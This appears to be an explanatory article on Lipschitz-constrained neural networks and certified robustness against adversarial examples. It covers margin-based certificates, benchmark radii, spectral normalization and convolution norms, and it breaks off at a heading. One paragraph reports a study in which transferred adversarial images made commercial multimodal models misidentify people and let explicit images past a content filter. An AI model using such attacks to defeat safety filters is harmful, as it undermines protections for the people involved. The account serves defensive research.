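# Lipschitz-constrained neural networks: building them, certifying with them and judging the results

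## What a Lipschitz constant says about a neural network

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. It is named after Rudolf Lipschitz, a nineteenth-century German mathematician who used the condition to study Fourier series and differential equations. A Lipschitz-constrained neural network is designed so that this number is small and known. The best-developed use is in image classification, where knowing the constant makes it possible to prove that no sufficiently small change to an image can alter the network's answer. Ordinary networks come with no such proof, and a great many of them, even accurate ones, misclassify images that differ imperceptibly from ones they classify correctly.

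### Adversarial examples

An image classifier takes a picture as a long list of numbers, the brightness values of its pixels, and computes a score for each class, such as "cat" or "truck". It predicts the class with the highest score. Software often then converts the scores into probabilities, which doesn't change their order, but the theory of Lipschitz networks mostly uses the raw scores.

A very small change to the input can change which score is highest. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used numerical optimization to search for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it to a wrong class they had chosen. On AlexNet, an eight-layer network for recognizing photographs, they found changes too faint to see that made the network label several unrelated photographs "ostrich". They called such altered inputs adversarial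 examples.

In their experiments on handwritten digits, one small network misread only 1.64% of the test digits. Changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart, reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise about 17 times as strong left the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got about half of them right. So the direction of a change matters far more than its size, which is why ordinary testing on noisy images rarely reveals the problem.

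The weakness has persisted through several generations of models. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used a basic, decade-old attack on publicly available image encoders, then tested the altered images on commercial systems whose workings they could not inspect, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They made hundreds of attempts to make a model mistake one person for another or to get explicit images past a content filter. Success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models.

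Proving anything about small changes to an image requires a measure of their size, and two are common. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The maximum norm is the largest change in any single pixel. On a digit image of 784 pixels, turning one black pixel white has size 1 in both norms, but the two can differ widely. Shifting every pixel by 1/32 has size 0.031 in the maximum norm and √784/32 = 0.875 in the Euclidean norm. A guarantee therefore has to specify which norm it uses. Most work on Lipschitz networks uses the Euclidean norm, as do the figures below unless stated otherwise.

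### Surviving attacks and proving that none exists

Failed attacks on a defense, however many, cannot prove that no attack will succeed. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested nine defenses from a single leading conference, all claimed to resist an attacker who knows the whole network. Seven seemed strong because they spoiled the gradient, the slope information that an attack follows toward a wrong answer, without removing the adversarial examples. When Athalye and colleagues adapted their attacks, six of the seven defenses failed completely and one failed partly. They also pointed out that an attacker needs only one success, whereas a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

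The two defenses without this flaw were forms of adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. This doesn't prove that the network resists untried attacks. Complete verification expresses the network and the permitted changes as constraints, and a solver either proves that the prediction holds or finds a counterexample. Randomized smoothing classifies many copies of the input with random noise added, takes a majority vote, and uses the size of the majority to calculate a distance within which the vote will not change. This guarantee has a small, chosen probability of being wrong.

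Verification and smoothing both require a lot of computation. Complete verification is NP-complete for networks with the common ReLU activation, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out, so no known method runs in a manageable time on every large network. Verification tools are still an active field, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks in that year's contest. For smoothing, *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) used 10,000 noisy samples in its certification runs. Certifying a Lipschitz-constrained network's prediction takes one ordinary pass through the network, and the guarantee is deterministic.

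Brau and colleagues stress that how hard a network is to fool is separate from how easy it is to prove things about. A network may resist every attack even if there is no way to prove that it does. For a linear classifier, a short formula gives the exact distance from any input to the nearest point where the decision changes, but that distance may be tiny.

### The constant in one dimension

A function f has Lipschitz bound L if, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

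‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

where the double bars stand for the chosen norm. The Lipschitz constant is the smallest L for which this holds. For a function of one variable it is the steepest slope anywhere on the graph. The line 3x + 1 has constant 3. The absolute value |x| has constant 1, in spite of its corner. The parabola x² has no Lipschitz constant on the whole line, since its slope grows without limit.

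Suppose now that f decides between two classes, "cat" when its output is positive and "dog" when it is negative. At some input the output is 6, and the Lipschitz constant is known to be 3. The output must fall by 6 for the answer to flip, and it can fall by at most 3 per unit of distance, so the input must move by at least 2. Evaluating f once and knowing its constant is therefore enough to show that every input less than 2 away gets the same answer. With more than two classes, the gap between the highest score and the runner-up replaces the output 6.

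The Lipschitz constant reflects the function's steepest slope anywhere. If a function is flat almost everywhere but very steep in one small region, that region determines the constant, and the guarantee shrinks accordingly, even at inputs far from it.

### From a single layer to the whole network

A basic feed-forward network alternates between linear layers and nonlinear activation functions. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W and adds a fixed vector b. The activation function is usually ReLU, which replaces every negative number in the result with zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

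For the linear layer, take two inputs and subtract their outputs. The vector b cancels, and what remains is W(x − x′). The Lipschitz constant is therefore the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector, which mathematicians call the operator norm of W and write ‖W‖. Its value depends on how one measures length. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, give both cases:

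- In the Euclidean norm it is the largest singular value of W, also known as the spectral norm. A matrix turns a sphere of inputs into an ellipsoid, and the largest singular value is the ratio of the ellipsoid's longest half-axis to the sphere's radius.
- In the maximum norm it is the largest absolute row sum: ignore the signs of the weights, add up each row and take the biggest total. An attacker who may shift every input by a fixed amount does the most damage to one output by matching each shift to the sign of its weight, and the effects then add.

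A Lipschitz constant depends on the norm used to measure distance. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 2) and (−1, 1) stretches the direction (1, 1) by a factor of 2.83 and the direction (1, −1) by 1.41, so its Euclidean constant is 2.83. In the maximum norm, its constant is 4, the larger of its absolute row sums, 4 and 2.

ReLU has constant 1. If two inputs are both positive, ReLU leaves their difference unchanged. If both are negative, the difference becomes zero, and if they lie on either side of zero, ReLU removes the part of the gap below zero. The difference in each coordinate therefore never increases, so neither norm can grow. Other activations have their own constants, and published values have not always been correct. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that the sigmoid, an S-shaped activation, has constant 1/4, although earlier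 work had given it as 1.

It remains to put the layers together. Let f have constant A, and let g, with constant B, act on the output of f. Then

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(x′))‖ ≤ B · ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ B · A · ‖x − x′‖

The first step applies the definition to g and the second applies it to f. If A is 2 and B is 3, an input change of 0.1 becomes at most 0.2 after the first function and at most 0.6 after the second. This is the composition rule: constants multiply. Repeating it through a network with weight matrices W₁ to Wₙ, and counting each ReLU as 1, gives

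L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖Wₙ‖

The right-hand side is the layerwise product bound, which can be computed from one number per layer, without any data. The argument is short enough for a computer to check, and Tobler and colleagues used it to build a certifier with machine-checked proofs in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025).

Cisse and colleagues warned in *Parseval Networks* (2017) that a network's Lipschitz constant can grow exponentially with depth. If each layer has a constant of only 1.5, the product of these constants is about 3,300 for twenty layers and more than 600 million for fifty.

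### The first measurement, and what it can certify

This way of analyzing a network goes back to the paper that named adversarial examples. To look for an explanation of these examples in the layers, Szegedy and colleagues computed an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of each layer of AlexNet. The last three layers are ordinary matrices. The first five are convolutions, which slide small filters across the image. A convolution is also linear, and a Fourier transform breaks its enormous matrix into many small ones whose largest singular values are easy to compute. The middle column of the table lists their bounds. The last column shows the bounds multiplied together, which Szegedy and colleagues did not do.

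| Layer of AlexNet | Upper bound on its constant | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Convolution 2 | 10 | 27.5 |
| Convolution 3 | 7 | 192.5 |
| Convolution 4 | 7.5 | 1,444 |
| Convolution 5 | 11 | 15,881 |
| Fully connected 1 | 3.12 | 49,550 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4 | 198,000 |
| Fully connected 3 | 4 | 793,000 |

Pooling layers, which keep the largest value in each small patch, have constant 1, so they don't change the product. The product leaves out AlexNet's normalization layers, which Szegedy and colleagues bounded with a separate formula.

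If the top score beats the runner-up by 10, a comfortable lead, dividing 10 by the bound of 793,000 gives a guaranteed distance of at most 0.000013. An ordinary image file stores each pixel value in 256 steps, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the smallest possible change to a stored picture is about 0.004, in one pixel. That is about 300 times the guaranteed distance, so the guarantee is valid but covers no image file other than the original.

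Bounds are much larger for deeper networks. Delattre and colleagues report a product bound of 2.34 × 10¹⁰ for an ordinary 110-layer residual network. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zou, Balan and Singh, 2018) gives a bound of 9.67 × 10¹² for the convolutional part of GoogleNet, a deeper successor of AlexNet. Even limiting the weights may not reduce the bound enough. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025), Newhouse, Hess and colleagues trained a language model of 145 million parameters with a cap on its weight matrices. To match the 39.4% accuracy of an ordinary model, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴ (in a rescaled Euclidean norm). A version with a bound below 10 reached 21% accuracy.

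The bound accounts for some of this, because the direction that one layer stretches most is seldom the one that the next layer stretches most. Szegedy and colleagues noted that a large bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist. But a sharper estimate would not help an ordinary network much, because its scores really do change steeply. Brau and colleagues plot the scores of a standard 56-layer network around one small photograph. The correct class leads by 10.2, but the lead disappears within a distance of about 0.07, an average drop of nearly 150 per unit of distance. No method could correctly certify a radius above 0.07 at that image. For a network with Lipschitz constant 1, they certify a distance of 0.24 on the same photograph.

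Based on their table, Szegedy and colleagues suggested penalizing each layer's bound during training, and wrote that small bounds guarantee that no adversarial examples can appear. Small bounds alone are not enough, because the guarantee depends on the gap between scores relative to the Lipschitz constant. Dividing all of a network's scores by a million divides both the constant and the gaps by a million, and the network still makes the same mistakes on the same inputs.

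Two tasks remain, and Brau and colleagues divide the subject in the same way. The first is to build a network whose constant is small and known, however deep it is. The product bound, which was useless on AlexNet, becomes a design rule here, because the product is 1 when every layer has constant 1. The second is to train that network to put a wide margin between the right class and its strongest rival, even though its scores can no longer change quickly from one image to the next.

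## Turning a score margin into a certified radius

The earlier "cat" or "dog" example had a single output, so one constant limited how fast the decision could change. With more classes, the prediction changes when another class's score overtakes the top score. The top score can fall while the other rises, so the gap between them can close faster than either score changes, and a certificate has to account for both changes.

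### The certificate and its proof

Let f give one score per class, and let y be the class with the highest score at the input x. The margin is the lead over the runner-up:

M = f_y(x) − max f_j(x), over all classes j other than y

Suppose f has Lipschitz constant L, with the same ℓp norm measuring both inputs and score vectors. An ℓp norm raises the absolute entries of a vector to the power p, adds them and takes the p-th root. The Euclidean norm is the case p = 2, and the maximum norm is the limit as p goes to infinity. Then no change to the input smaller than the following radius can alter the prediction:

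certified radius = M / (L · 2^(1/q)), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The extra factor is √2 in the Euclidean norm, where q is 2, and 2 in the maximum norm, where q is 1. The proof treats each rival j separately.

1. Change the input by δ. Let a be the amount by which the top score falls and b the amount by which the rival's score rises. The gap shrinks by a + b.
2. The whole score vector can move by at most L‖δ‖. Since a and b are the sizes of two of its changes, up to sign, |a|^p + |b|^p is at most (L‖δ‖)^p.
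3. Under that limit, a + b reaches its maximum when a = b. Each is then L‖δ‖ / 2^(1/p), and their sum is 2^(1−1/p) · L‖δ‖, which equals 2^(1/q) · L‖δ‖.
4. The gap was at least M to begin with, so it stays positive while 2^(1/q) · L‖δ‖ is less than M. The same holds for every other rival.

In the maximum norm, a and b in step 2 can each be at most L‖δ‖, so the gap can shrink by as much as 2L‖δ‖.

If a network with Euclidean Lipschitz constant 1 gives an image the scores 2.1, 1.7 and 0.3, the margin is 0.4 and the certified radius is 0.4/√2 ≈ 0.283. Researchers often compare networks at radii of 72/255 (0.282) and 108/255 (0.424). This prediction is narrowly certified at the first radius but not at the second. At a distance of 72/255, the top score drops to 1.9003 and the runner-up climbs to 1.8997 in the worst case.

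No factor smaller than √2 would be valid for every network. For example, a function that returns its two inputs unchanged as two scores has a Lipschitz constant of 1. At the input (0.4, 0), the margin is 0.4 and the nearest tie is at (0.2, 0.2), which is 0.4/√2 ≈ 0.283 away.

The published formulas do not all agree. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2019) states that, in the maximum norm, a prediction is safe from changes smaller than ε if the margin exceeds Kε/2, where K is the Lipschitz constant. The derivation above requires 2Kε, so the paper's condition gives a radius four times too large. A network with one input x and the scores x and −x shows the error. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, and at x = 1 the margin is 2. The scores tie at x = 0, a distance of 1 away, which matches the factor of 2. The published condition would certify every change smaller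 than 4, including a move to x = −2, where the other class has the higher score. Anil, Lucas and Grosse also co-wrote *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019), which proves the theorem for general p with the correct factor.

### Local slopes or one constant

*Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) gave the first guarantee of this kind for individual inputs. For each rival class, it bounds the slope of the score difference within a ball around the input, rather than using one constant for the whole network. It then divides the score gap at the input by this bound and keeps the smallest result. The guarantee cannot extend beyond the ball, but a larger ball may include steeper regions, so the method uses the ball size that gives the largest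 certified distance. For a linear classifier, this distance is exact.

Hein and Andriushchenko expected an ideal classifier to be nearly flat within each class and steep between classes, a shape for which a global Lipschitz constant is least informative. Their local bounds were up to eight times smaller than global ones, but they derived them only for kernel methods (classifiers that compare an input with stored training examples) and networks with one hidden layer, and each input needs its own calculation.

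Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, went back to a global constant, which needs to be calculated only once after training to cover all inputs. They proved the √2 formula and applied their certificates to a 16-layer network. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, answered the objection about steep transitions, at least in theory. They showed that if local constants certify some finite set of points, another function makes the same predictions on those points and certifies them all with its global constant. The function they construct rises at a constant rate with distance from the decision boundary. They caution that training may not find such a function.

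### A sharper radius from the last layer

The factor √2 assumes that the top score and its rival respond to a change in exactly opposite ways. The weights of the last layer show how far two particular scores can really diverge. Let h be the network up to its last linear layer, with Euclidean constant K, and let w_j be the row of weights that produces the score of class j. Then

f_y(x) − f_j(x) = (w_y − w_j) · h(x) + a constant

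The gap is a linear function of h(x), and its own Lipschitz constant is the length of w_y − w_j. By the composition rule, the gap changes at most K‖w_y − w_j‖ times as fast as the input. This gives a separate distance for each rival, and the smallest of them is the radius:

certified radius = smallest value, over all rivals j, of (f_y(x) − f_j(x)) / (K · ‖w_y − w_j‖)

Tsuzuku and colleagues also state this version and use it in their experiments. It is never worse than the √2 formula with L set to K‖W‖, because the distance between two rows of a matrix W is at most √2 times its spectral norm.

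Suppose that in the example above K is 1, the last layer has spectral norm 1, and the rows of the two leading classes differ by a vector of length 1.2. The radius against the runner-up becomes 0.4/1.2 = 0.333. The third class trails by 1.8, and its row can differ from the winner's by at most √2, so the radius against it is at least 1.8/√2 = 1.27. The image is now certified at 72/255 (0.282) but still not at 108/255 (0.424).

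The runner-up does not always set the radius. If two rival classes trail the winner by 0.4 and 0.6, and their rows differ from the winner's by 0.8 and 1.4, dividing each margin by its row difference gives distances of 0.5 and 0.43, so the third-place class sets the radius. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues, 2023) takes the same minimum over rivals but estimates the Lipschitz constant of each score difference through the whole network.

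The pairwise constants do not depend on the input, so the machine-checked program in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* computes them once and stores them. It then uses them to check whether any given score vector can be certified at any given radius. There is one constant for each pair of classes, which means 45 constants for ten classes and 499,500 for a thousand.

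The pairwise formula also allows more freedom in the last layer. If the layer's rows all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, its constant is 1, but changing one row's direction disturbs the others. Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*, argue that learning about one class then overwrites what the network has learned about the others, which matters more as the number of classes grows. Leaving the rows unconstrained did not work well either, because they grew long and the certificates shrank. They instead fixed each row's length at 1, let it point in any direction, and certified with the pairwise formula. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small color photographs in 100 classes, this raised one network's clean accuracy by 4.80 percentage points and the share of images it both classified correctly and certified at 36/255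 by 4.71 points.

A network can also apply the test itself and abstain when the test fails. Leino and colleagues add an extra output equal to the highest score any rival could reach within the radius, plus the most that the top score could lose. The network abstains if this output is the largest. Their simplest version adds the separate constants of the two scores. With constants of 1 and a radius of 72/255, the extra output in the example is 1.7 + 2 × 0.282 = 2.26, which exceeds the top score of 2.1, so the network abstains. With √2 in place of 2, the extra output is 2.099 and the network answers. Leino and colleagues also give a tighter version that uses the constant of the score difference.

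### Certified robust accuracy

Certified robust accuracy (CRA) is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which it certifies at least a stated radius. The following example uses five invented inputs and a network with Euclidean Lipschitz constant 1.

| True class | Prediction | Margin | Certified radius | Counts at 36/255 (0.141) | Counts at 72/255 (0.282) | Counts at 108/255 (0.424) |
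|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | cat | 0.90 | 0.636 | yes | yes | yes |
| dog | dog | 0.40 | 0.283 | yes | yes | no |
| truck | truck | 0.65 | 0.460 | yes | yes | yes |
| cat | cat | 0.10 | 0.071 | no | no | no |
| dog | cat | 0.80 | 0.566 | no | no | no |

Clean accuracy is 80%. CRA is 60% at the two smaller radii and 40% at the largest.

The fourth image may be safe at 36/255 even though we cannot certify it. CRA is therefore a lower limit on accuracy under the worst possible attack, and real attacks give an upper limit. Li and colleagues report both for a network trained on CIFAR-10, which is like CIFAR-100 but has ten classes. Its clean accuracy was 72.2%. Its CRA at 36/255 was 58.3%, and their strongest gradient-based attack left 64.1% of the images correctly classified, so its accuracy under the worst possible attack lies between those two figures.

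A CRA figure means little without its radius, and the choice of radius can reverse a ranking. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) compares its 256-million-parameter network with an older design made of almost-orthogonal layers. On CIFAR-10, the newer network has the higher CRA at a radius of 36/255, 73.2% to 64.0%, but the older one leads at 108/255, 49.0% to 43.3%. The older network's clean accuracy is much lower, 71.6% against 85.0%.

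### What the benchmark radii mean in pixels

The denominator is 255 because one step of a color value in an image file is 1/255 on the scale from 0 to 1. A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 values in all.

A Euclidean radius of 36/255 covers a change of up to 36 steps in one color value, or a change of one step in each of 1,296 values, since √1,296 = 36. Changing all 3,072 values by one step gives a distance of √3,072/255, or about 55/255, which exceeds the first benchmark radius of 36/255 but is well within 72/255. At 108/255, every value can change by almost two steps. Few people would notice any of these changes if they were spread over a whole picture.

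The radius 36/255 appears in Wong, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*. They had been certifying against changes of up to 2/255 in the maximum norm and wanted a Euclidean ball of about the same volume, so they multiplied the maximum-norm radius by √(d/π), where d is the number of dimensions. For handwritten digits, with d = 784, this converts a radius of 0.1 to 1.58. For CIFAR, it gives 36/255 only if d is the number of pixels, 1,024. With all 3,072 color values, it would give about 63/255. The choice of 36/255, the most common benchmark in the field, is therefore somewhat arbitrary, but it still allows a fair comparison between networks.

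The digit radius of 1.58 has a clearer meaning. Wong and colleagues found that any two digits in the collection are at least 3.24 apart, and the radius is just under half that distance. If images of two different digits were closer than twice the radius, the balls around them would overlap, and no classifier could classify both correctly and certify both at that radius.

The same radius is a weaker requirement on a larger image. On a color photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a radius of 36/255 allows an average change of less than a tenth of a step per value. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, Hu and colleagues also report CRA at radius 1, the usual choice for randomized smoothing, which still allows only about two thirds of a step per value.

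### What a certificate leaves open

The last image in the table is a dog that the network calls a cat, with a certified radius of 0.566. The certificate correctly proves that the network also calls every image within that radius a cat. As Brau and colleagues point out, a certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. CRA can exclude such cases because test images have labels. Images seen in use have no labels, and a large certified radius is not evidence that the prediction is right.

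The theorem also assumes that L is a true upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the network as it actually runs, and errors in the code can make that assumption false.

A guarantee in one norm often gives only a weak guarantee in another. A Euclidean radius r on an input with d values guarantees a maximum-norm radius of only r/√d, because an attacker may change every value at once. For one digit classifier, Tsuzuku and colleagues certified a median Euclidean radius of 1.02, which corresponds to 0.036 in the maximum norm. They acknowledge that a slower method designed for the maximum norm had certified a radius of 0.1 for more than 94% of examples on the same kind of network.

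Changes that look trivial to a person can be very large in either norm. Raising every color value in a CIFAR image by 10 steps changes the image by 2.17 in Euclidean norm, about five times the largest of the three benchmark radii, 108/255. A certificate at that radius therefore does not guarantee that the network would give the same answer for the brightened image.

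## Spectral normalization: dividing a layer by its largest singular value

If σ is the largest singular value of a weight matrix W, the matrix W/σ has Lipschitz constant exactly 1 in the Euclidean norm. In spectral normalization, each layer stores an unconstrained matrix W, multiplies its input by W/σ, and updates σ whenever training changes W. If the activations also have Lipschitz constant 1, the layerwise product bound is 1 at any depth.

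*Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method to stabilize training, not for certification. A generative adversarial network trains a generator to make images and a discriminator to tell them from real ones. The generator learns from the slope of the discriminator's output, which can grow without limit unless it is constrained. On ImageNet, unnormalized networks collapsed early in training, while spectrally normalized ones learned to produce decent images.

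Computing every singular value of every layer at each training step would be slow. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, is quick to compute, and dividing by it would also keep the layer's Lipschitz constant at or below 1. It equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it is never below σ, but it can be far above it. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix whose singular values are all equal, it is 31.6 times σ, and the divided layer would shrink every input by that factor.

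### Power iteration

Power iteration estimates σ using only matrix-vector products. It starts from a random vector v of length 1 and repeats three steps:

1. Compute Wv. Its length is the current estimate of σ.
2. Rescale Wv to length 1 and call the result u.
3. Compute Wᵀu, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. Rescale it to length 1 and use it as the next v.

Take the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), whose singular values are 2.2882 and 0.8740, and start from (1, 0).

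| Round | v | Wv | Estimate of σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 |
| 2 | (0.894, 0.447) | (2.236, 0.447) | 2.2804 |
| 3 | (0.857, 0.514) | (2.229, 0.514) | 2.2881 |

The method works because any v is a mixture of the matrix's singular directions, and each round multiplies each component by the square of its singular value. Here the squares are 5.236 and 0.764, so the unwanted component loses a factor of 6.9 relative to the other in every round. The error of the estimate shrinks faster still, by a factor of about 47. (A start exactly at right angles to the top direction would never find it, but a random start has probability zero of landing there.)

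No estimate can exceed the true value σ, because each is the factor by which W stretches one particular vector, and σ is the largest such factor. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (Gouk, Frank and colleagues, 2018) points out that this holds however poor the approximation is.

Power iteration converges slowly when many singular values are close to the largest, which can happen in a large matrix. Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, tried it on random matrices of size 2,000 × 1,000. On average, the estimate of the largest singular value was 3.3% too low after 10 rounds and 0.14% too low after 100. Some runs needed up to 5,000 rounds to converge fully.

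### One step per update, and the gradient

Training needs far fewer rounds of power iteration because one update barely changes W. Miyato and colleagues keep the vector from the previous update and run a single round from there, so the estimate tracks the largest singular value as W changes. This adds little computation, and with images of 48 × 48 pixels, training took about as long as without normalization.

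The estimate lags a little. In Miyato and colleagues' measurements, the spectral norms of the normalized layers mostly stayed between 1 and 1.05, although two layers were off by more than 0.1 early on. If seven layers each have a norm of 1.05, the product is 1.41, which is harmless when the aim is stable training but would invalidate a certificate that assumes a constant of 1.

Backpropagation has to take into account that σ itself depends on W. Write Ŵ for W/σ and G for the gradient of the loss with respect to Ŵ. The gradient with respect to the stored matrix is then

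(1/σ) · (G − ⟨G, Ŵ⟩ · uvᵀ)

where ⟨G, Ŵ⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and u and v are the vectors from power iteration after convergence. The matrix uvᵀ is the derivative of σ with respect to W. If σ were a fixed number, only the first term would remain. Miyato and colleagues interpret the second term as a penalty on the top singular direction whose strength adapts to the data. When the layer's output and the gradient at that output point in similar directions, the term keeps the matrix from concentrating on one direction.

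Doubling W leaves Ŵ unchanged, so the gradient with respect to W is at right angles to W, and scaling up the weights cannot by itself lower the loss. Implementations usually treat u and v as constants during backpropagation, which gives the right gradient only once they have converged.

### Normalizing, penalizing, projecting and clipping

A year before spectral normalization, *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (Yoshida and Miyato, 2017) used the same one-step power iteration in a penalty. It added (λ/2) · Σσ² to the training loss, where the sum runs over the layers and λ sets the strength. This adds λσuvᵀ to each layer's gradient, which reduces the largest singular value and leaves the others unchanged. σ settles where the penalty and the classification loss balance, so its value isn't fixed in advance.

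The penalty was meant to improve accuracy on new images, and the results were mixed. On CIFAR-100 with very large training batches, it raised one network's test accuracy from 63.9% to 69.7%. Weight decay, which penalizes all singular values, reached 67.1%. With small batches, weight decay did slightly better, with 71.8% against 70.9% for the penalty.

Gouk and colleagues instead impose a hard limit, here called λ, on each layer's norm. After each update, they divide a weight matrix by σ/λ if its norm σ exceeds λ and otherwise leave it unchanged. With d layers, the whole network's Lipschitz bound is λ^d, provided the norms are accurate. Spectral normalization also scales up matrices whose norm is below the limit, which this projection leaves unchanged.

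Both methods rescale the whole matrix. Clipping lowers only the singular values above the limit, which is the smallest correction as measured in the Frobenius norm. It requires all the singular values and their directions. Sedghi, Gupta and Long made clipping practical for convolutions in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (2018). The table applies the four methods to the example matrix and to a smaller one, with a limit of 1.

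| Method | When it acts | 2.288 and 0.874 become | 0.5 and 0.2 become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization | in every forward pass during training | 1 and 0.382 | 1 and 0.4 |
| Spectral norm penalty | through the gradient | slightly less than 2.288, and 0.874 | slightly less than 0.5, and 0.2 |
| Projection | after each update | 1 and 0.382 | 0.5 and 0.2 |
| Clipping | every so many updates | 1 and 0.874 | 0.5 and 0.2 |

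### The norm of a convolution

A convolution's kernel has four dimensions: output channels, input channels, filter height h and filter width w. Yoshida and Miyato flattened the last three into one, which gives a matrix with a row for each output channel, and used the spectral norm of that matrix. The original spectral normalization method of Miyato and colleagues divides by the same matrix norm, although Brau and colleagues describe spectral normalization as dividing by the norm of the convolution itself.

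The two norms differ because neighboring patches overlap. For example, if four pixels form a ring and each output is the sum of a pixel and its right-hand neighbor, the flattened kernel is the single row (1, 1), with norm √2 ≈ 1.414. But the convolution maps the input (1, 1, 1, 1) to (2, 2, 2, 2), so its norm is at least 2. Dividing the kernel by 1.414 would still leave the layer with a Lipschitz constant of 1.414.

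The norm of the flattened matrix T can be lower than the norm of the convolution, but never higher. The output at each position is T times the patch of input under the filter, so its length is at most ‖T‖ times the length of the patch. Each pixel lies in at most hw patches, so the squared lengths of all patches add up to at most hw times the squared length of the image. The norm of the convolution is therefore at most √(hw) · ‖T‖. It is also at least ‖T‖, because an image that is blank outside one patch can produce an output ‖T‖ times its own length at a single position. For a 3 × 3 filter, the flattened norm can thus be too low by a factor of 3, and over ten such layers the error can reach a factor of 3¹⁰, or 59,049.

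Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Fantastic Four*, proved this upper bound and three others that flatten the kernel differently, and took the smallest of the four. They tested it on ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier trained on ImageNet. In the first layer, which has 7 × 7 filters, the true norm is 15.9, the flattened norm is about 4.1 and their bound is 28.9. For the 3 × 3 layers, the bound is at most about 1.55 times the true norm.

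### Exact values from the Fourier transform

For large images, the full matrix of a convolution is too big to write out and decompose. Singla and Feizi calculate that the matrix for the first layer of a typical ImageNet network would have 802,816 rows and 150,528 columns. The Fourier transform used for the AlexNet bounds avoids building this matrix if the convolution uses circular padding, which means that the image wraps around at its edges, as in the ring example.

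On a ring of pixels, shifting a wave by one pixel multiplies it by a complex number of size 1. A convolution adds up shifted and weighted copies of its input, so it multiplies each wave by a single number, the Fourier transform of the kernel at the wave's frequency. For the kernel (1, 1) on four pixels, the four numbers have sizes 2, 1.414, 0 and 1.414. These sizes are the layer's singular values, and the largest, 2, is its norm.

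With several channels, each frequency has a small matrix instead of a number, with one row per output channel and one column per input channel. Sedghi and colleagues proved that the singular values of all these small matrices together are exactly those of the layer. Their program computes them in two lines of code. For an n × n image with m channels in and out, this takes on the order of n²m²(m + log n) operations, whereas decomposing the full matrix takes on the order of n⁶m³.

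Clipping the singular values of a 32-layer network's convolutional layers every 100 updates during training reduced its test error on CIFAR-10 from 6.2% to 5.3% with a limit of 0.5, and to 5.5% with a limit of 1. The procedure does not enforce the limit exactly, because clipping produces a filter as large as the image, and cutting the filter back to its original size can push the layer's norm above the limit again.

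Most image networks pad with zeros instead of wrapping around, so the circular result is only an approximation for them, as *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020) stresses. The error is usually small, but the circular value can be too high or too low. One layer in Delattre and colleagues' table has 4.39 for circular padding and 4.41 for zero padding, although they write that their circular bound was always above the zero-padded norm on ResNet-18. The 4.41 comes from power iteration, so the true value can hardly be lower.

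A zero-padded convolution gives the same result as surrounding the image with a wide enough border of zeros, applying the circular convolution and cropping. Neither adding zeros nor cropping can increase a vector's Euclidean norm, so for a k × k filter, running the Fourier computation on a grid k − 1 pixels larger in each dimension gives a valid upper bound on the layer's largest singular value.

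The same bound covers layers with a stride, which skip positions, because skipping only removes outputs. *Existence, Stability and Scalability of Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reports no practical method for computing all the exact singular values of these layers, and uses power iteration for the largest and smallest. Gouk and colleagues run power iteration on any convolution without building its matrix, by replacing multiplication by W with the convolution and multiplication by Wᵀ with the transposed convolution, which backpropagation already uses. This accounts for stride and padding automatically, but the estimates still approach the largest singular value from below.

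### Gram iteration: bounds from above

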